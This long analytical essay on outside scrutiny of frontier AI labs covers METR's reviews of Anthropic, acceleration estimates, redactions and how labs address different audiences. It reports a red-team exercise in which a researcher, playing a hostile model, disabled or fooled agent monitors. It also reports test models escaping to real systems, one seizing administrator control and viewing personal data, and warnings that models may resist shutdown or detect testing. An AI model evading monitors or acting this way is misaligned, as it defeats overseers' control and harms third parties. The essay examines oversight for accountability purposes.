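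Amodei's plan also depends on governments acting quickly on what they learn, and he thought their early steps were already at least a year behind the technology. He accepted that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to propose them before the danger was clear. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and no federal testing law of the kind he had proposed in June was in place.

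## Outside checks of what labs publish against what they know

US federal law doesn't require frontier labs to let outsiders check their claims, so outsiders usually see a lab's internal evidence only if the lab agrees. In 2026 Anthropic showed a good deal of its evidence to METR, the nonprofit where Cotra works. METR could then compare Anthropic's public statements about automating AI research with what the company knew.

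### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the model couldn't automate those either.

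Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests no longer helped much with the first step. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, focuses on that survey.

METR had fairly good access for this review. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the company's follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also had material from an earlier project: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

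The most important survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so the question could not show whether employees thought the chance was "very low".

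The survey's wording may also have led people to give low answers. Anthropic told participants that the survey would help it decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the follow-ups.

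METR also disputed the reasoning. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction, research wouldn't be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously. Showing that a model can't replace a researcher therefore doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would become automatable before other dangerous fields.

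METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports, after months of use, that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. This is a concern for internal models, which have no record of public use because the lab hasn't released them.

Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication entirely, but did neither. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. It wants future agreements to drop the general veto. It also recommended larger and more neutrally worded surveys, and asked Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on research.

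### Eleven weeks of access

METR soon saw much of that data. From 12 August to 29 October its staff worked on the November report about the pace of Anthropic's research, which METR titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR's staff saw:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers;
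- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback;
- figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents;
- records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
- counts of code written, internal surveys, and documents on research done by AI alone.

They also interviewed about 15 important employees, but couldn't ask about particularly sensitive topics. They met often with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information.

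METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main published support for this is the benchmark estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The interval is narrower than METR's overall range, presumably because METR also had doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

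Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution to that increase would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown since.

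Employees gave much higher numbers. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already warned, when discussing its own survey of AI use, that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

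Even if the employees were right, the company could be moving only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, perhaps because that half is spent waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the old time, or about 54%, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the figure still implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

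METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months. But it wasn't confident in the result, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

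METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, thezvi wrote, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The finding is somewhat more credible because the evaluators changed their minds after seeing the evidence. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, most of the project's staff had come to believe in a doubling, but disagreement and a lot of uncertainty remained.

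### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training the newest of these in July (Model 2, in METR's naming), August or September (Model 3), and September or October (Model 4).

The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, but the extra, internal models help determine what kind of change took place. Thezvi pointed out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. The internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

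Suppose, for example, that the index used to rise by one point a month, and a model released in April was far above the trend. If April was a one-off jump, a model from June should score about 2 points higher than April's, and a model from October about 6 points higher. If the pace has doubled, the gaps should be 4 and 12 points. Random variation in test scores could easily hide the 2-point difference between the two predictions for June, but would be less likely to hide the 6-point difference for October. In this example, an outsider who sees nothing newer than the June model can't tell a one-off jump from an acceleration.

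If a lab always released its models after the same delay, outsiders would see the same curve as the lab, some months late. They would be misled for longer if the lab started keeping its best models for itself, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2. METR's assessment shortened the monitoring lag in one respect, because within about three months of the end of their training the public learned that Models 3 and 4 existed, though it learned much less about what they could do.

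### The August report

Anthropic's second risk report came out on 14 August, two days after METR began its work. The 186-page report covered February to July. According to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had stopped being informative. The company wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

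METR read the public report, a private version, and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the most direct evidence on whether labs tell the public what they know, because the same people read the published account and the data behind it.

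Part of the gap has innocent explanations. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, while METR measured the pace in October. METR also compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace doubled but would have reached 1.2 times its old level without the extra AI help, that help made research about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore have sincerely said "not yet twice as fast". But a legislator who read that sentence would probably not have expected an outside group to report a doubling soon afterwards.

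In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was surprised by how much Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in the August report, including the existence of Model 2. On the capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Readers could have drawn quite different conclusions depending on which result they looked at first.

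As thezvi noted, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so. METR's criticism came from a separate project and became public almost 12 weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had trained at least one more model.

The difference may matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. Cotra thought, from reading her colleagues' report, that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, said on 5 November that the company would share its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

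### The argument over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

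McCandlish worried about giving rivals a roadmap partly for safety reasons. In the statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full, he wrote that doing so would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said the company was still assessing the tradeoff.

METR replied that the public now had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. It was concerned because much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. When the experts who can see the evidence can't agree on what it means, outside experts have the most to contribute, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

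Only METR and Anthropic know exactly what is missing, but public descriptions identify four kinds of material. Some kinds are probably much more valuable than others to rivals and to overseers.

| Missing material | Use to a rival lab | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What is driving the speed-up | High, since a rival could copy it | High, since it helps to show whether the speed-up will feed on itself |
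| Analysis of bottlenecks | Fairly high, since it suggests what to fix or buy next | High, since it helps to show how long fast progress could last |
| More detailed estimates of acceleration | Low to moderate, since they reveal position more than method | High, since rules and plans depend on the pace |
| Full description of the data METR saw | Low, apart from hints about what Anthropic tracks | Moderate, since it lets others judge METR's work |

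McCandlish's argument is strongest for the causes of the speed-up. A detailed account of them would be pure method disclosure, and a rival with enough chips could start using it the same week. An overseer would also want that account, but could learn a lot from a summary, such as the 80% estimate.

The argument is weaker for the detailed estimates of acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish the 1.9 figure, and a month later Kaplan published the company's pretraining curve, which also shows its pace. If Anthropic could safely release those, it needs a more specific reason to withhold more detailed estimates of the same thing. Publishing the estimates might reveal the particular techniques they are tied to, which would be a good reason to withhold them.

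The bottleneck analysis is the hardest case. METR published its conclusion that it saw no convincing evidence of a major obstacle within 12 months. This already encourages rivals, because it suggests that more investment will keep producing results. The supporting detail could help them more. But without that detail, outsiders have little way to test a conclusion that METR itself doubted, and a government planning for 2027 needs to know how much weight to give it.

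Some of what METR saw would interest almost nobody but rivals. For example, records of which employees had contributed to which advances would help a competitor's recruiters, but a legislator wouldn't need them.

Earlier reviews caused much less trouble. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found them justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where explicitly noted. Anthropic removed nothing from the May review.

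The subject of the November assessment probably explains much of the change. Evidence about why research has sped up could help someone build a better model, unlike evidence about whether a model would sabotage its developer. As the speed of AI research becomes a larger part of the risk, the evidence most useful to overseers will increasingly be what labs most want to keep from each other.

Anthropic's two reasons apply mainly to publication, and less to a confidential report to officials, who don't train competing models. Thezvi supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted Congress to read METR's full report. That would help Congress but not the independent researchers whose interpretations METR wanted.

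### Anthropic's own figures and a checklist

Anthropic also publishes measurements without an outside reviewer, such as its September figures on AI's role in its research, the oversight of its agents and its allocation of computing power. A list of what a lab could reasonably tell people helps in judging how much such figures reveal.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains such a list. It covers any model that a lab uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. A public model that helps to train its successor can cause problems inside the lab that customers never see. The table lists some of the paper's questions, with examples of what Anthropic has made public.

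| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Examples from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests relevant to AI research | Model 2's scores in August; the pretraining curve in December |
| Usage | What work the models do; how long they run without a person steering; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | Claude's "large majority" share of merged code in August; AI's role in research in September |
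| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors its models; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors | The rate of blocked agent decisions in September; METR's test of the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses the lab forbids; who has access; how staff can report concerns | A 24-hour period of alignment testing before wide internal use of Mythos Preview |

Anthropic has therefore published something in every category, but some of the figures are hard to interpret. One blocked agent decision in 47,000 still amounts to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in total. A rate that low could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. If the monitors caught only half of the bad decisions, the true rate would be about one in 23,500. An outsider would need to know how often the monitors miss bad decisions, which is why Charnock and colleagues ask both which safeguards the lab has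 and whether it has tested them.

They picked out four disclosures as especially useful and not very costly for companies:

1. Which worrying behaviours the lab monitors for, and what it plans to do if it sees them.
2. How the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones.
3. Which safety mitigations cover the internal models.
4. What proportion of changes to the systems that train frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

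Outsiders can't answer the last of these questions from the rate of blocked decisions or from Claude's share of the code. A company where Claude writes 90% of the code could have an expert read all of it or none of it. The answer would help outsiders judge whether people still control how the next model gets made, and would give a rival almost nothing to copy.

None of the four concerns how a lab divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues include one such question in their full list, about the share of internal use that goes to internally deployed models. They warn that a lab may feel compelled to shift computing power towards automated AI research if it sees a rival do so. They suggest publishing only rough or relative figures and giving the rest to regulators or assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements.

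Anthropic's figure of about 6% for safety work mostly follows that advice. It is a percentage of an unstated total, so a rival can't work out from it how much computing power Anthropic uses for anything. However, the figure covers safety research, whereas the advice was about the share used to run internal models.

In December, alongside the pretraining curve, Kaplan wrote that outside estimates of training compute are typically too high, a useful correction for anyone who tracks AI by counting chips. If a lab needed less compute than people thought to reach a given capability, better methods must have contributed more. METR's finding that compute growth didn't explain the acceleration also suggests this. Better methods are a problem for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, as Amodei's testing proposal in June would have, because they can let a lab reach a dangerous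 capability below the threshold.

A rival could use Kaplan's correction too. A smaller lab that had assumed it couldn't afford to compete might now think it could, if it found the right methods. But Kaplan didn't disclose those methods, so the lab would still have to find them itself.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days or whenever a lab's internal use of AI changes significantly, whichever comes first. Anthropic's August report covered about six months. New internal models finish training every month or two, so even a 90-day schedule could miss one or two of them unless the lab, which decides what counts as a significant change, issued an extra report.

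They admit that outsiders may find such reports hard to verify, but think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because SB 53 creates a written record that regulators can later check. The August report suggests that this is too optimistic, or at least addresses the wrong problem. Anthropic didn't need to write anything false for METR to conclude that the public version understated the acceleration. Regulators who later check the written record would catch a false number more easily than a misleading impression.

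Compulsory reports may also discourage labs from looking closely at their own internal practices, because they would have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep some findings confidential to make labs less defensive. That might produce more honest reviews, but the public would again have to trust the reviewers.

### Evaluators with lasting access

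Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to take in embedded evaluators, whose ongoing access could solve some of these problems. Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation. McCandlish said that the November assessment had begun well before Anthropic's commitment and was separate from it, so the 11 weeks of access were a precursor to embedding.

In an earlier project, closer to ordinary employment, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems it uses to watch its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. He played the part of a hostile model. METR (2026) reported that he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do what he did, because they do much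 of their planning in writing that monitors can read.

The result is more informative than a count of blocked decisions because it shows how the monitors fail. But it depends on models continuing to plan in readable text, and OpenAI's Astra reportedly does some of its reasoning without words. Charnock and colleagues add that Rein found several specific new vulnerabilities, which the company could then fix. Publishing a list of them would have helped attackers more than legislators, so private access was clearly the better choice in this case.

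An evaluator with lasting access inside the company could have compared the draft of the August report with the internal data and objected before publication. She would also have seen Models 3 and 4 when they finished training. She could have noticed things she hadn't known to ask about, which is the advantage Cotra hopes to get from total transparency.

An outside evaluator needs to be able to report what it finds, as well as have access. In May, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review but removed nothing. In November, METR could publish its conclusions freely but had to leave out most of its best evidence. An embedded evaluator will see even more sensitive material, so its conclusions may be more reliable, but the public may see less of the evidence behind them.

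The evaluator's independence matters more in that situation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models and computing credits for its research. It also needs their permission to assess them again. Its criticism of both the February and the August reports suggests that this dependence hasn't made it timid. A less established evaluator might find it harder to tell a company that had given it access that the company's evidence was inadequate.

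### Labs other than Anthropic

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its risk report on February and March 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment of the risks of internal use across several companies. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the labs might escape control. It didn't measure how fast the labs were improving their models.

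OpenAI has also let outsiders examine particular systems. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model before release, tried to defeat the company's monitoring of internal agents, and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen their models' inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

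The November assessment, however, covered only Anthropic. The public learns about the pace inside OpenAI mainly from OpenAI itself, including from Pachocki's perplexity chart. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

As a result, Anthropic may look like the lab where AI research is speeding up most, simply because it let someone measure the speedup. Its rivals now know roughly how fast it is moving, but it has no equally reliable figure for them. For labs to slow down together, each will need to see what the others are doing, and an evaluator working at only one company can't provide that. METR would have to make the same measurement at OpenAI and Google, over the same months and preferably with the same index, before anyone could say which of the three labs was pulling ahead.

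## Who is told what

People outside a lab can check its candour, though more crudely than insiders can, by comparing what it tells different audiences about the same thing. Anthropic offers an unusually good case from 2026, when within a few months it sold shares to the public, lobbied for new laws and restricted access to a model it considered dangerous. It therefore addressed investors, lawmakers, selected companies and the general public.

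### Reasons to tell some people and not others

A lab can tell different people different things without acting in bad faith. It may withhold a detail because an attacker could use it, or because a competitor could. It may also stress different true facts to different people, depending on what it wants from them. These motives should produce different patterns in what the lab tells each audience.

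| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting security | The lab tells people who can fix the problem, and tells everyone else once they have | The secrecy outlasts the danger, or covers facts no attacker could use |
| Protecting commercial secrets | The lab shows regulators or assessors the details in confidence, but keeps them from rivals | Rivals already know the details, or couldn't use them |
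| Persuading | Each audience hears the version most likely to win its money, votes or goodwill | The lab volunteers facts that the audience would rather not hear |

The best evidence of motive would be emails in which staff discuss whom to tell, like the Microsoft exchange that came out in the Google antitrust case. Without such emails, it helps to imagine each audience reading what a lab told the other. If investors would be startled by what the lab told legislators, it has probably tailored its message, even if everything it told both groups is true.

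### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that one of them, the internet company Cloudflare, ran the model on more than 50 of its code repositories and concluded that it was a different class of tool. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

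Employees knew about the capability roughly two months before the public did, a slightly shorter gap than Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. Partners could use it about two months before everyone else.

In a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei said that Anthropic had waited until it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that waiting had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The sequence fits a security motive well, since the people who could repair software got access first and the restriction ended within months. But restricted access also made the model harder for competitors to distil and introduced Anthropic to many large organisations that might become customers, so the company may have lost less than Amodei suggests.

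A lab could restrict an ordinary model to make it look impressive, so it matters whether Mythos's claimed abilities were real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, although Anthropic's April announcement had featured the flaws Mythos found. The restriction still made sense, because attackers need to exploit a flaw, not just know about it.

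Anthropic limited access to Mythos to selected partners. According to the blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic also described the danger differently depending on what it was arguing. In his June policy essay, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. That same month, the US government objected to Anthropic's released models because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak.

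Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because Amodei was describing everything Mythos could do, while the June dispute was about what one jailbreak had exposed. Dozens of security executives also took Anthropic's side in a letter, calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. A cynic would still say that Anthropic called its models alarming when it wanted regulation and ordinary when the government threatened its product, and a legislator who had read only the essay would have been surprised by the second statement.

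### One delay, described twice

On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company mentioned in the risk section that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table draws on quotations and summaries by Tech Trenches, by EconoTimes in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and by Freedom Bunker in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

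| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Purpose | Protect the model's weights from theft | Protect the weights and improve the model's alignment |
| Cost | Slower capability gains than competitors, and possibly less revenue | A "very substantial" delay, since leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart |

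Tech Trenches calls this "Same fact, two audiences" because the fact was presented as a business risk before the listing and as safety leadership after it. The blog adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, so only the company can confirm that it delayed anything. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay made headlines, but the blog admits that the essay may have had little to do with the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

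The innocent explanation is that the two documents serve different purposes. Companies use the risk section of a prospectus to explain what could hurt the business, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Amodei wrote the essay to argue for a law, so he naturally explained what the delay was for. Anthropic also didn't hide the first version from the public. Hindustan Times put the delay in the headline of its report, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

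The innocent explanation is more convincing for the cost than for the purpose. Anthropic acknowledged the cost in both documents, although in the essay it also serves to show the company's sincerity. Only the second account mentions alignment. Anthropic may have added alignment work between October and November, or it may have thought investors would worry more about a misaligned model than about theft. It may also have wanted the delay to sound more public-spirited. A dated internal record of why it postponed the training run would settle this, and an embedded evaluator could ask to see one.

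Some employees must have known about the change in priorities before the public did. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, by the time of the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The delay was separate from an earlier pause, which Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September. During that pause, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic told the public only afterwards.

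### What investors heard about the dangers

Investors had seen a draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus by late September, about four weeks before the company published it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Reuters obtained a copy of the draft, in which about 80 of the 261 main pages, or 31%, dealt with risks. The share was 14% for SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June.

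Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company also admitted it couldn't fully assess a model's safety if the model might detect that it was being tested. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning in the final version of the S-1 that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

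A company that warns shareholders about a risk is harder to sue if the risk comes true, so lawyers tend to include everything, and the warnings are weaker evidence of candour than they seem. A document can also be alarming by Wall Street's standards and still be mild by Anthropic's. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. After a close reading, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

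The last of these is the best evidence of tailoring in the episode. In October, the month of the filing, Amodei gave Calvin a long list of things Anthropic had done for safety that cost it money, including the wait over Mythos. He wanted critics to believe that Anthropic would sacrifice money for safety, while shareholders would prefer that it didn't do so too often. Both statements were public, though, so anyone could compare them.

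Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement show a similar tension. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Five weeks later, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He asked Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

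The positions can be reconciled, though they might have surprised an investor who had bought shares because of the loop. Anthropic already uses Claude for much of its research and objects only to removing people altogether. A company can also believe that it must speed up if its rivals do, and still prefer a rule that slows everyone. In thezvi's account, Anthropic told investors much the same thing, that it would pace development only if the industry did so together. It had also warned them, according to CBS News, that models could pass on hidden flaws to their successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate.

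Anthropic disclosed some different facts in its prospectus for investors than in its publications for the general public. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had just published a figure of 6% for safety's share of its research computing power. A company faces more legal risk for a rough estimate in a prospectus than for one on its website, which may fully explain the omission. The final prospectus, though written for shareholders, gave the public more detail than Anthropic's safety publications had about four models that reached real computer systems during safety tests. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and looked at someone's personal data.

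In March 2023, Anthropic published its policy of not wishing to speed up AI progress. The following month, TechCrunch reported on a leaked fundraising document in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic may have believed both statements. But it used the private one to raise money for a larger model, and that claim is close to the most dangerous belief in models of racing, that a small lead now decides everything.

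### What lawmakers heard

In June 2026 Amodei publicly called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. On 16 October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to people in Congress, and the full text came out three days later. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department try to stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, probably including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

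Within days, one of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the language on state laws. In the November essay, Amodei opposed broad limits on what states could do and wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards.

Tech Trenches concludes that the private version shows what Anthropic really wants. That is possible, but a draft bill is also a bargaining document, and Anthropic may have written what it thought Congress would pass. Thezvi described the draft as a variation on an existing bill, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, which doesn't fit a simple attempt to gut regulation. He still wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei told Calvin that the company could have handled the matter better.

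He said the same about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" for Claude hacking outsiders and said the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this account. Investors got a similar explanation for the four escapes, that a testing partner had left internet access on by mistake, but they also got dozens of pages on how models might misbehave. Lawmakers who relied on the letter would have been less worried than investors who read the prospectus.

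Anthropic could be sincere about the danger and still choose its words to suit each audience. After David Sacks accused Jack Clark of fear-mongering in October 2025, the journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic looks worse in such comparisons partly because it has published more to compare. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 but hasn't made its prospectus public, so outsiders can't compare its warnings to investors with Altman's public warnings.

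The clearest case of OpenAI telling lawmakers something different from what it said in public is from Europe. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act while Altman toured the world calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. As with Anthropic's bill, a charitable reading is that Altman was mostly talking about future systems, while the lobbying was about existing ones. Bores's complaint about OpenAI's opposition to compulsory audits in Massachusetts suggests that the practice has continued. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence, but it set no threshold or date and did not propose who would enforce them.

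OpenAI has also told employees things it kept from outsiders. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff and the board that April, but didn't tell the public or the FBI because the hacker hadn't taken any customer data and seemed to be a private individual. Security and commercial secrecy are reasons not to publish the stolen details, but neither explains why the company didn't tell the FBI about the theft.

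OpenAI has sometimes volunteered unflattering facts. In August 2026 it said it was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it belongs to Alphabet and has no prospectus of its own. The best-documented dispute is still over whether Google held back its chatbot for safety or to protect its search business, which came up in the antitrust trial. In September 2026, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Kilpatrick's public remark would be evidence of targeting only if Google had told regulators at the time that it saw no such signs, and no document shows that it did.

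### Rules that decide who hears

The law requires some differences between audiences. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports and the summaries of risk from internal models from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for an incident report. Lawfare notes that both laws' main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

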